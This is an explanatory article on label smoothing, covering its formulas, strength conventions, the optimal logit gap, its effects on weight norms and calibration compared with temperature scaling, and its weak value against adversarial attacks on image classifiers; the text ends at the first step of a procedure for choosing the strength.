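# Label smoothing against overconfident classifiers, and what it does for adversarial robustness

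## What label smoothing is and the two problems it is used for

Label smoothing is a method for training classifiers, the models that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. An ordinary training label puts all the probability on the correct class. Label smoothing moves a small share of it, commonly about a tenth, onto the other classes. The network, the data and the rest of the training procedure stay the same.

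Practitioners use label smoothing against two weaknesses of neural networks. The networks tend to assign their predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies, and small deliberate changes to an input can make them misclassify it. The evidence is much stronger for the first use than for the second.

### Logits, softmax and hard targets

A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, sorts pictures into ten classes, such as airplanes, automobiles and birds. For each image, the network computes ten scores, called logits, one per class. Logits can have any size and either sign, so a function called softmax converts them to probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all ten results.

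p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_10))

Suppose the picture shows a bird, the bird logit is 5 and the other nine logits are 0. Since e⁵ is about 148.4 and e⁰ is 1, softmax gives "bird" a probability of 148.4/157.4, or 0.943, and every other class about 0.006. The highest of the ten probabilities is the network's confidence. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding 100 to all ten would leave them unchanged. The useful quantity is therefore the logit gap, the true class's logit minus another class's, which is 5 here.

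Training compares these probabilities with a target. A hard, or one-hot, target is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the other nine. The usual loss, cross-entropy, measures the disagreement between a target q and the network's probabilities p as −Σ q_k ln p_k. With a hard target, only the true class's term remains, so the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that class's probability, here −ln 0.943, or 0.059.

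If the bird logit rises from 5 to 10, the probability of "bird" climbs to 0.9996 and the loss drops to 0.0004, even though the network had already classified the picture correctly. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the logits widens, and no finite gap brings it to zero. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is p_k − q_k. For the true class under a hard target, this is p_k − 1, which is always negative. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, and the network's weights grow with it.

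### The smoothed target

Label smoothing replaces the hard target y with a mixture:

q = (1 − α)y + αq′

Here α is the smoothing strength and q′ is a distribution over the classes. In standard label smoothing, q′ is uniform, giving 1/K to each of the K classes, including the true one. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the hard target's 1 shrinks to 0.9 and then every class receives an additional 0.01, so the bird picture's target becomes 0.91 for "bird" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes.

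With label smoothing, the loss rises from 0.509 at a logit gap of 5 to 0.900 at a gap of 10, because the network then gives almost no probability to nine classes that should each have 0.01. The loss is lowest when softmax returns exactly 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, which finite logits can produce. This minimum is 0.500 rather than zero, so the training curves of smoothed and unsmoothed runs have different lower limits.

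Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues named the method in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a paper mainly about the design of an image-recognition network. They raised two problems with hard targets. A network that learns to put full probability on every training label may overfit, meaning that it fits the training set but does less well on new images. It also adapts slowly once the gaps between logits are large, because the gradient is bounded between −1 and 1. They interpreted the smoothing formula in two ways. The first is that the trainer keeps the true label with probability 1 − α and otherwise draws a label at random. The second is that the loss is a sum of two cross-entropies, one against the hard target with weight 1 − α and one against the uniform distribution with weight α, so training includes a constant, mild pull towards the uniform distribution.

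Softened targets are older than the name "label smoothing". In the 1980s, researchers training some of the first networks with backpropagation used targets of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, because their output units would have needed infinitely large weights to reach 0 or 1. John Platt later built softened targets into a method for calibrating classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues added the general formula for many classes and tested it on ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes. They used α = 0.1, which makes the target 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The share of images whose top answer was wrong fell from 23.1% to 22.8%, and the share whose true class was missing from the top five fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. They call the gain consistent, but it is small compared with the gain from changing the same network's first layer, which cut the top-answer error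 from 22.8% to 21.6%.

The method spread anyway, helped by costing next to nothing. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, collected results from other fields. In speech recognition, one system's word error rate fell from 8.9% to 7.0% or lower. In English-to-German translation the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 25.3 to 25.8, although the model's perplexity got worse, from 4.67 to 4.92. (Perplexity is higher when a model gives less probability to the words that actually occur, so a model trained to hold some probability back will tend to pay there.)

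### Three conventions for the strength

Two papers that report "smoothing of 0.1" may have used different training targets. Szegedy and colleagues and Müller and colleagues spread the removed probability over all K classes. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, spread it over only the K − 1 wrong classes, which they call the standard form. In other papers, the symbol stands for the probability that stays on the true class. The table uses β for the strength in the second convention and p in the third, and the final column converts each to α.

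| Convention | True class gets | Each other class gets | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, spread over all K classes | 1 − α + α/K | α/K | α |
| β, spread over the wrong classes | 1 − β | β/(K − 1) | βK/(K − 1) |
| p, kept on the true class | p | (1 − p)/(K − 1) | (1 − p)K/(K − 1) |

The difference between the conventions depends on the number of classes. A β of 0.1 corresponds to an α of 0.1001 with 1,000 classes, 0.111 with ten, and 0.2 with two, so mixing them up in a two-class problem doubles or halves the strength. Confusing p with α is worse, because a p of 0.9 describes mild smoothing, whereas an α of 0.9 with ten classes leaves only 0.19 on the true class. Readers also can't rely on the letter to tell which quantity is meant. Szegedy and colleagues write ε for the strength, which is also the usual letter for the size of an adversarial attack.

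In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the whole method is one argument:

```python
loss = torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(label_smoothing=0.1)(logits, labels)
```

According to its documentation, PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* uses the uniform mixture from the 2015 paper, and smoothing defaults to 0.0, which leaves the targets hard. The function takes raw logits and applies softmax itself, so code that applies softmax first will apply it twice. For a q′ that is not uniform, the user can pass a probability for each class as the target, but PyTorch does not check that they sum to 1.

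In *What is the formula for cross entropy loss with label smoothing?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user mixed up the conventions and asked why a hand-written loss disagreed with the built-in one. The hand-written code assigned 0.9 to the true class and 0.1/9 to each of the other nine, while PyTorch assigns 0.91 and 0.01.

### Overconfidence

A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. If it assigns a confidence of 0.95 to its predictions on a thousand images, about 950 of them should be correct. An overconfident network has higher confidence than accuracy. Hard targets encourage overconfidence because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower the loss by widening the gaps between logits. This pushes its confidence towards 1 whether or not its accuracy on new images improves. Müller and colleagues cite earlier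 work showing that modern networks are overconfident even though they perform better than older, better calibrated ones.

Overconfidence matters whenever another step relies on the classifier's probabilities, such as a rule that sends every case below 0.8 to a human reviewer. In machine translation, a search procedure takes the network's probabilities as input, so errors in confidence can change the translation.

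The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the test predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those differences, weighting each group by its size. Take 100 test images in two groups:

- On 60 images the confidence is 0.95, and 51 of the answers are right. Accuracy is 0.85, so the difference is 0.10.
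- On 40 images the confidence is 0.60, and 26 of the answers are right. Accuracy is 0.65, so the difference is 0.05.

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Real evaluations use more groups; Müller and colleagues use 15 in their plots. The network in this example is overconfident in the larger group and underconfident in the smaller one. The ECE counts both as error, so you can't tell from it alone which way a model errs. This is a limitation when evaluating label smoothing, which lowers confidence and can lower it too far.

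### Adversarial examples

Good calibration on ordinary images does not protect a classifier against images altered on purpose. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit called the budget ε, so that the model misclassifies it. In the most common setting, ε limits the largest change to any single pixel value (the maximum norm, or ℓ∞). On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, which means each colour value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. People can usually still see what the picture shows.

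Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes matter because they add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n input values and the weights have average size m, then moving every value by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 can move the score by about 96 times the average weight. In one of their experiments, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. That experiment allowed changes of 0.1 on rescaled pixels, which is not directly comparable with 8/255. The network was both overconfident and easy to fool, but reducing a network's confidence does not necessarily make it harder to fool, because it can misclassify an altered image at 60% confidence as well as at 97%.

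Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the loss. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target network, so they build adversarial examples against another model and try them on the target. This often works because different models tend to misclassify the same examples.

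Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported that the same CIFAR-10 network scored 46% against a strong white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks on the same images. Because a weaker attack gives a higher figure, robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the best possible attack.

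A handful of attacks recur throughout the literature:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step, moving every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its designers built it for speed and not to find the smallest successful change.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and clips the result to the budget. PGD, projected gradient descent, does the same from a random starting point inside the budget, and often repeats the attack from several such points.
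- DeepFool treats the classifier as roughly linear around the input and steps repeatedly towards the nearest boundary with another class.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradient descent to look for the smallest change that lifts a wrong class's logit above the true one's. It works on the logits themselves, not on the training loss.

PGD is the usual benchmark attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard one. Goibert and Dohmatob point out that the evaluator can set ε directly in FGSM and BIM, but not in DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. To get a robust accuracy from the latter two, the evaluator has to check afterwards which of the changes they found are within ε.

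The main defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples made afresh against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the weights, δ the change to the input x, and L the loss. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then lowers the loss at the point PGD found. This takes a lot of computation, since ten PGD steps per image add ten gradient computations to every training update. The resulting network may also lose accuracy on unaltered images.

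Label smoothing has no such drawback, which explains much of its appeal as a defence. Goibert and Dohmatob found that it improved robustness against FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes instead that this robustness is incomplete and breaks down under attacks with larger steps, restarts or different starting points. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) classifies robust training methods. It lists label smoothing as a remedy for unreliable labels and overconfidence, and puts adversarial training in a separate group, with the methods that guard against changed inputs.

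## Choosing the smoothing strength: the effect on logits and weight norms

Label smoothing affects a network mainly through the logit gap. The gap that minimizes the smoothed loss depends on the smoothing strength α and the number of classes K.

### Why hard targets never let training finish

The simplest example has two training points in different classes, at x = 1 and x = −1, and a classifier with a single weight w. The gap between the two logits is wx, so the true class leads by w at both points. The average cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−w)). Its derivative, −1/(1 + e^w), is negative for every w, so gradient descent always increases w.

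Once w is large, each step adds roughly e^(−w), so w grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 1, w reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase in steps adds about 2.3. The loss at those points is about 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

With α = 0.1, the two targets are 0.95 and 0.05, and the loss is lowest at w = ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94. In the same run, w comes within 0.02 of that value after 100 steps and settles there.

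Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) warn in section 7.5.1 of their textbook *Deep Learning* that a softmax classifier with hard targets may never converge, because softmax can't output a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They introduce softened targets as a model of labelling mistakes.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights diverge on every linearly separable dataset, meaning one that a linear classifier can sort without error. Their proof rests on the fact that adding a small multiple of any separating weight vector to the current weights widens the gap at every training point, which lowers the loss there. No finite weight vector can therefore be a minimum, and the weight norm (the overall size of the weight vector) goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero.

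They also found where the weights go. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ points in the max-margin direction, the one whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. In the two-point example ŵ is 1, which gives the logarithmic growth above. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/ln t, so halving that error takes roughly the square of the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes late training in this setting as growth in the norm combined with a slow rotation towards the max-margin solution.

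Because the rotation is slow, long training on hard targets can still improve the classifier, as Soudry and colleagues point out, even when its training error is zero and its validation loss is rising. Their main theorem covers linear classifiers under plain gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and they note that Adam, a popular optimiser with adaptive learning rates, changes the direction. *Divergence of Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu et al., 2025) shows that the parameters of neural networks also diverge under cross-entropy, given a condition on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. Real training runs end after a fixed number of passes through the data and usually penalise large weights, so the weights become large but remain finite.

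### The optimal logit gap

Write M_i for the logit gap between the true class and wrong class i. Under softmax, −ln p_i is larger than −ln p_t by exactly M_i, where t is the true class. Substituting this into the smoothed cross-entropy, as *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* does, splits the loss in two:

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−M_i)) + (α/K) Σ M_i

Both sums run over every class except the correct one. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy with a hard target, and the second is a penalty that grows linearly with each gap. At a gap of 10, this penalty accounts for nearly all of the bird picture's smoothed loss of 0.900.

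The derivative of the loss with respect to one gap is α/K − p_i. Training therefore widens the gap to a wrong class while that class has a probability above α/K, and narrows it when the probability is below α/K. At the minimum every wrong class has probability α/K, all the gaps are equal, and their common size is

m = ln(p_t/p_i) = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

The table gives this optimal gap for several class counts. The last column shows the approximate range of logits that *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* reports from its experiments on CIFAR-10.

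| α | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 | Measured logits, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit | −5.00 to 15 |
| 0.1 | 2.94 | 4.51 | 6.80 | 9.11 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.20 | 3.71 | 5.99 | 8.29 | −0.45 to 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.73 | 3.19 | 5.46 | 7.76 | −0.40 to 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 4.62 | 6.91 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 2.49 | 4.72 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

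The measurements fit the formula well. At α = 0.1 the logits span 5.05, compared with an optimal gap of 4.51. At α = 0.5 they span 2.5, compared with 2.40, and at α = 0.9 they span 0.78, compared with 0.75. The span should be slightly larger than the gap because it runs from the lowest logit to the highest over many images. With hard targets the span is 20, and more training would presumably increase it.

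For a fixed α, the optimal logit gap grows with the number of classes. At α = 0.1, going from 10 classes to 1,000 doubles it from 4.51 to 9.11, and getting a gap of 4.51 with 1,000 classes would take α = 0.92. The target confidence barely changes, from 0.91 with 10 classes to 0.90 with 1,000. The removed tenth is spread over many more wrong classes, so each gets less and the gap to each is wider. The same α can therefore be used to cap confidence on datasets with different numbers of classes, but reproducing an effect that depends on the size of the gap requires recomputing α.

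### From logits to weights

The formula limits logits directly but weights only indirectly. A network's last layer computes each logit by multiplying the features, which are the outputs of the previous layer, by that class's weight vector. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the logits unchanged, so label smoothing alone doesn't determine how large the weights are. Many pairs of earlier layers can be rescaled in the same way.

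Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, settles this trade. Suppose a single weight w and a single feature h produce a gap m = wh, and the training loss includes (λ_W w² + λ_H h²)/2. For a given m, this penalty is smallest when its two parts are equal, where it equals √(λ_W λ_H) · m. The squared penalties on w and h thus become a linear penalty on the gap, the same form that label smoothing adds, so weight decay acts like an increase in α.

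Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, solved the full version of this problem. Their model treats the last-layer features as free variables with a penalty of their own. It assumes equally many training examples per class and at least as many feature dimensions as classes. With N training examples, their solution amounts to using the optimal-gap formula with α replaced by

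α′ = α + √(KN) · √(λ_W λ_H)

For example, if the weight-decay term is 0.05, a ten-class network with hard targets has an optimal gap of 5.25, the same as a network with α = 0.05 and no decay. Using both reduces the gap to 4.51, the same as α = 0.1 with no decay. If α′ reaches 1, the optimal gap is zero and the classifier gives every class the same probability. A network with strong weight decay therefore already has a smaller optimal gap than the table gives for its α, before α is raised.

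In this solution, the norms of the classifier weights and the features are both proportional to the square root of the gap if the decay settings stay fixed. Halving the gap shrinks each norm by about 29%. The formula is less useful for predicting exact values, because ordinary weight decay penalises the weights that produce the features, not the features themselves, so a training script has no setting that corresponds directly to λ_H.

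Experiments on real networks show the predicted trend. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and STL-10 (10 classes). They trained for 800 epochs (passes through the data) with a weight decay of 0.0005 and no data augmentation, to observe the late phase of training. At α = 0.05, the classifier weights and the features had much smaller norms than with hard targets, and both norms kept falling as α increased. They link the smaller norms to less overconfidence. When α came close to 1, the norms approached zero, noise dominated the classifier, and the test error rose quickly.

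Smoothed training also converged faster in these experiments. They attribute this partly to the condition number of the loss near its minimum, the ratio of its steepest to its shallowest curvature. Gradient descent is slower when this ratio is large. In their model, it equals K times the probability of the true class. For ten classes, α = 0.05 lowers it by only 0.45 from just under 10, so it can explain little of the speedup. The two-point example suggests a simpler reason. With hard targets, the curvature approaches zero as w grows, but with smoothing it is still 0.0475 at the minimum, so each step reduces w's remaining distance to its final value by a constant percentage.

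### Strength sets the norm more than the direction

A classifier's predicted class depends on the direction of its weights, not their size, at least in the linear case without an intercept. Changing α could therefore alter confidence a great deal and accuracy very little. In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) analysed when this happens in linear classifiers. Their loss is (1 − α) times the cross-entropy plus α times a convex penalty on the logits, such as label smoothing.

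Training with hard targets works toward the largest margin, pushing every example as far from the boundary as it can. A logit penalty instead makes each example's loss lowest at the same finite gap, z*. A linear classifier usually can't place all its training examples exactly at z*, so training clusters them around it as tightly as the data allow.

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the gap over the examples. Multiplying the weights by a constant multiplies both μ and σ by that constant, so the ratio σ/μ depends only on the direction of the weights. For a given μ, a wider spread never lowers a convex loss on average. The best direction therefore has the smallest σ/μ, and the best norm along it puts μ close to z*. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the best mean gap is z*/(1 + σ²/μ²), slightly below z*.

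The theorem identifies this direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a classification rule from 1936 that weighs the difference between the class averages against the scatter within the classes. It doesn't depend on α. The proof requires one of two conditions:

- The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, in which case any convex loss with a single minimum will do.
- The loss is exactly quadratic in the logit, in which case the inputs can have any distribution as long as there are more training examples than input dimensions.

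Label smoothing's loss is not quadratic and image features are not Gaussian, so the theorem is only approximate in practice. The approximation should be good when the logits are close to z*, where any smooth loss is roughly quadratic. Beck and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with noise that had heavier tails than a Gaussian. The direction changed abruptly between α = 0 and positive α, then stayed nearly constant as α increased, while the norm varied strongly with α. Across positive α, the direction varied less when the noise was closer to Gaussian. The direction did change with α in a case designed to be difficult, with three data points and a loss far from quadratic.

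To check this on real images, they froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained only a linear classifier on its 512 features, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and 9,000 for testing. Accuracy jumped when they switched on the penalty and then levelled off, with some deviation at small α. This is limited evidence that the direction stays constant, because they penalised the squared size of the logits instead of using label smoothing, and they measured accuracy instead of direction. Their theory includes a case where the direction changes while accuracy stays constant, so constant accuracy doesn't show that the direction is constant. They also leave open what happens when a network learns its features and its classifier at the same time.

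In the full networks of Guo and colleagues, test error followed a U-shape as α increased, but it changed surprisingly little between α = 0.02 and α = 0.8. Over that range, the optimal logit gap for ten classes falls from 6.2 to 1.3. Accuracy is evidently a poor guide to choosing α, because a wide range of values gives nearly the same accuracy with very different confidence.

A very small α takes effect late in training. In the two-point example, the weight stops growing at 7.6 with α = 0.001, but even with hard targets it reaches only about 6.9 after 1,000 steps, so runs of that length with and without smoothing would look almost the same. Beck and colleagues observed an extreme form of this delay on synthetic data with a noiseless signal. Under weak penalties, the classifier first overfitted and much later found the solution that generalised, and the delay grew without limit as α approached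 zero.

### How an L2 penalty and an entropy penalty differ

An L2 penalty, the usual form of weight decay, also stops the weights from diverging, but it limits the weights directly, so the resulting gap depends on the scale of the inputs. In the two-point example, adding 0.005w² to the hard-target loss gives a weight and a gap of 3.36. If the points move from ±1 to ±10, the same penalty gives a gap of 7.23, because a smaller weight can now produce a larger gap. With label smoothing at α = 0.1 instead, the same move reduces the weight from 2.94 to 0.294 and leaves the gap at 2.94.

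Beck and colleagues found a related difference in classifiers with high-dimensional inputs. They modelled each input as a signal plus noise, some of it in directions unrelated to the signal. With a logit penalty and more examples than dimensions, strengthening this unrelated noise did not change the best test accuracy, because the classifier could shrink the corresponding weights and produce the same logits. With an L2 penalty, accuracy still depended on the noise. However, when the unrelated noise was weak, a classifier with no penalty could be more accurate than one with the logit penalty.

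The L2 and logit penalties also behave differently as they become weak. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result that an L2 penalty shrinking to zero leads to the max-margin direction, which gradient descent also approaches with no penalty. In the experiments of Beck and colleagues, even a weak logit penalty led to a different direction.

The entropy penalty is more closely related to label smoothing. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) subtract b·H(p) from the hard-target loss, where b is the strength of the penalty and H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. They argue that penalizing outputs has an advantage over penalizing weights, because probabilities have a natural scale, while the importance of one weight depends on all the others.

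Label smoothing and the entropy penalty are related through the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on their order. Label smoothing penalises KL(u‖p), the divergence from the uniform distribution u to the prediction p. The entropy penalty corresponds to the reverse divergence, KL(p‖u).

The order of u and p in the KL divergence matters in practice. KL(u‖p) grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) shows that it stays within ln K of the gap between the largest logit and the mean logit, so it is close to a linear penalty on that gap. KL(p‖u) never exceeds ln K and is almost flat once the network is confident.

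Setting the derivative of the entropy-penalised loss to zero gives an optimal gap m that satisfies m · p_t = 1/b. For b = 0.1, the optimal gap is about 10.0 with 10 classes and 10.3 with 1,000, so it hardly depends on K. But the penalty pulls the gap only weakly towards this optimum. With 10 classes and a gap two units above the optimum, the gradient that narrows the gap is several thousand times weaker than the gradient from label smoothing with α = 0.1 at two units above its own optimum.

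### Strengths that have worked

Pereyra and colleagues tuned both penalties on six tasks. For label smoothing, α = 0.1 was best for classifying handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, predicting the next word in English text, and translating English into German. For speech recognition with 61 sound classes, 0.2 was best. The translation system had a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 word pieces, for which α = 0.1 gives an optimal gap of 12.6, nearly three times the gap for ten classes. The same α worked across tasks with very different gaps, which suggests that target confidence matters more than the gap for ordinary accuracy.

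The best strength for the entropy penalty varied much more, from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to 2.5 in translation. Neither method was better on every task. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, the error was 7.04% with dropout alone (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), 6.89% with dropout and label smoothing, and 6.77% with dropout and the entropy penalty. The entropy penalty had a clearer advantage in next-word prediction, with a perplexity of 74.7 against 76.6 for label smoothing. Label smoothing did better in the speech task, with an error rate of 21.6% against 22.0%.

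Label smoothing at the usual strength can have very little effect on large language models. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three LLaMA 3 models to follow instructions, with and without label smoothing. Smoothing improved the calibration of the model with 8 billion parameters, but the benefit was considerably smaller at 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the model's final features relative to its vocabulary. A small model with a very large vocabulary is limited in how concentrated its predictions can be, so it has less overconfidence to remove.

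The optimal-gap formula is consistent with this explanation. With 100,000 classes and α = 0.1, the optimal gap is 13.7, and a model that can't produce gaps that large never reaches the point where smoothing would limit them. Measuring the gaps of a network trained on hard targets can therefore help in choosing a strength. If they are already below the optimal gap for the planned α, smoothing will probably change much less than it does on CIFAR-10.

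## Using label smoothing for calibration and checking the result

### Platt's softened targets

Calibration was already the purpose of softened targets in 1999, when John Platt wanted probabilities from support vector machines. These are two-class classifiers that output a score of any size, and only its sign determines the class. Platt fitted a curve that turns a score f into a probability:

P(positive | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

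The fit picks the A and B that minimise the cross-entropy on labelled examples. In place of the labels 1 and 0, Platt used the targets

t₊ = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and t₋ = 1/(N₋ + 2)

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Let r be the unknown probability that an example of the positive kind really is positive, and suppose every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally likely initially. After N₊ positives and no exceptions, the density of r is proportional to r raised to the power N₊, and its mean is (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2). The same argument with positives and negatives swapped gives the target for negatives.

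With 20 positives and 80 negatives, the targets are 21/22 = 0.955 and 1/82 = 0.012. In two-class label smoothing, these targets correspond to a strength of α = 2/(N + 2) for a class with N examples, which is 0.091 for the positives and 0.024 for the negatives. The rarer class gets more smoothing, and the smoothing decreases as data accumulate. A class with 20,000 examples would have an α of 0.0001, whereas modern label smoothing keeps α at about 0.1 regardless of dataset size.

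Platt's targets also guarantee that the fit has a finite solution, as Lin, Lin and Weng (2007) proved in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*. With hard targets, if every positive scores above every negative, fitting makes the curve steeper without limit, just as the weight keeps growing in the two-point example. The paper also fixes numerical faults in Platt's published code, and the corrected version is part of LIBSVM, a widely used library for support vector machines.

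### Temperature scaling and the 2019 comparison

Platt corrected the scores after training, without changing the classifier. Temperature scaling does the same for neural networks, with one parameter instead of two. It divides every logit by a temperature T before softmax, so a T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. With T = 1.4, the bird picture's logit gap shrinks from 5 to 3.57 and its confidence falls from 0.943 to 0.798. Accuracy doesn't change, because the classes stay in the same order.

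*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the most widely deployed correction of its kind. Practitioners usually choose the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out data. NLL is the ordinary hard-target cross-entropy, averaged over examples.

In 2019, Müller and colleagues compared temperature scaling with label smoothing on two image datasets and on English-to-German translation, where they measured calibration on the next token given the correct preceding tokens. Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 and also fitted temperatures to the smoothed networks. The table gives the ECE in each case.

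| Source | Data and network | Hard targets | Hard targets, fitted T | Smoothing | Smoothing, fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) | |
| | ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) | |
| | Translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (α = 0.1) | |
| Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.051 | 0.014 (T = 1.4) | 0.038 (α = 0.05) | 0.019 (T = 0.9) |
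| | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.099 | 0.056 (T = 1.3) | 0.067 (α = 0.05) | 0.065 (T = 1.1) |
| | STL-10, ResNet-50 | 0.105 | 0.013 (T = 1.5) | 0.125 (α = 0.05) | 0.021 (T = 0.6) |

Müller and colleagues concluded that label smoothing can calibrate a network without temperature scaling. On their three tasks, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 51% to 84%. A fitted temperature did slightly better on CIFAR-100 and in translation and clearly better on ImageNet, although they had not tuned α much for ImageNet. In all six rows of the table, hard targets with a fitted temperature have a lower ECE than smoothing alone.

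In the translation experiment, raising the temperature of the hard-target model improved its BLEU score slightly, but never to the smoothed model's level, so better calibration explains only part of smoothing's gain in translation quality. Yet the hard-target model had the better NLL at every temperature tested. Smoothing is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wants good translations, but a worse one if they need the probabilities themselves.

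In the later study, networks trained with smoothing had a higher ECE than those trained with hard targets on all three datasets, once both had a fitted temperature. Guo and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. The smaller norms reduce overconfidence, but smoothing also packs each class's features into a tighter cluster relative to the distance between classes. A misclassified test image then tends to land near the centre of the wrong cluster, where the network is confident.

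During a CIFAR-10 run, the clusters kept tightening, even among misclassified test images. After epoch 350, the average loss on those images and the test ECE both rose. Temperature scaling can undo a change in the norms, but it can't move an image out of the wrong cluster. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because tight clusters and poor calibration appeared together and nobody varied one while holding the other fixed. The remaining differences in ECE are also small, at most 0.01.

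### When smoothing makes a network underconfident

On STL-10, smoothing made calibration worse than hard targets did. The best temperature for the smoothed network was 0.6, and a fitted temperature below 1 means the network was underconfident. Guo and colleagues attribute this to exceptionally small norms.

Strong label smoothing can make a network very underconfident. With ten classes and α = 0.9, a value used in some work on adversarial examples, the target confidence is 0.19. A network that meets this target and answers correctly 95% of the time understates its accuracy by 0.76, so its ECE is about 0.76. A network with the same accuracy and a confidence of 1 on every image would have an ECE of 0.05.

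Mild smoothing biases the probabilities too. Suppose that 95% of the images that look a certain way are birds. The average hard-target loss on those images is lowest when the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.95. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule, and *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) points out that the smoothed loss is not one. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, its minimum is at 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.865. A network with enough data to reach that minimum would be underconfident. Smoothing helps in practice because hard targets usually leave a network overconfident, and the two errors partly cancel. If the network wasn't already overconfident, the bias from smoothing remains.

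*Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery* (2025), a study of seabed photographs, found that label smoothing raised the ECE in many of its tests by making the classifier underconfident. Temperature scaling then brought it back to about the baseline. The study recommends checking a network's calibration before adding any method that lowers confidence.

### A procedure for choosing the strength

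The check needs labelled examples that the network never trains on, and it should include temperature scaling as a rival.

1. Set aside a validation set for making choices and a test set for the final measurement.
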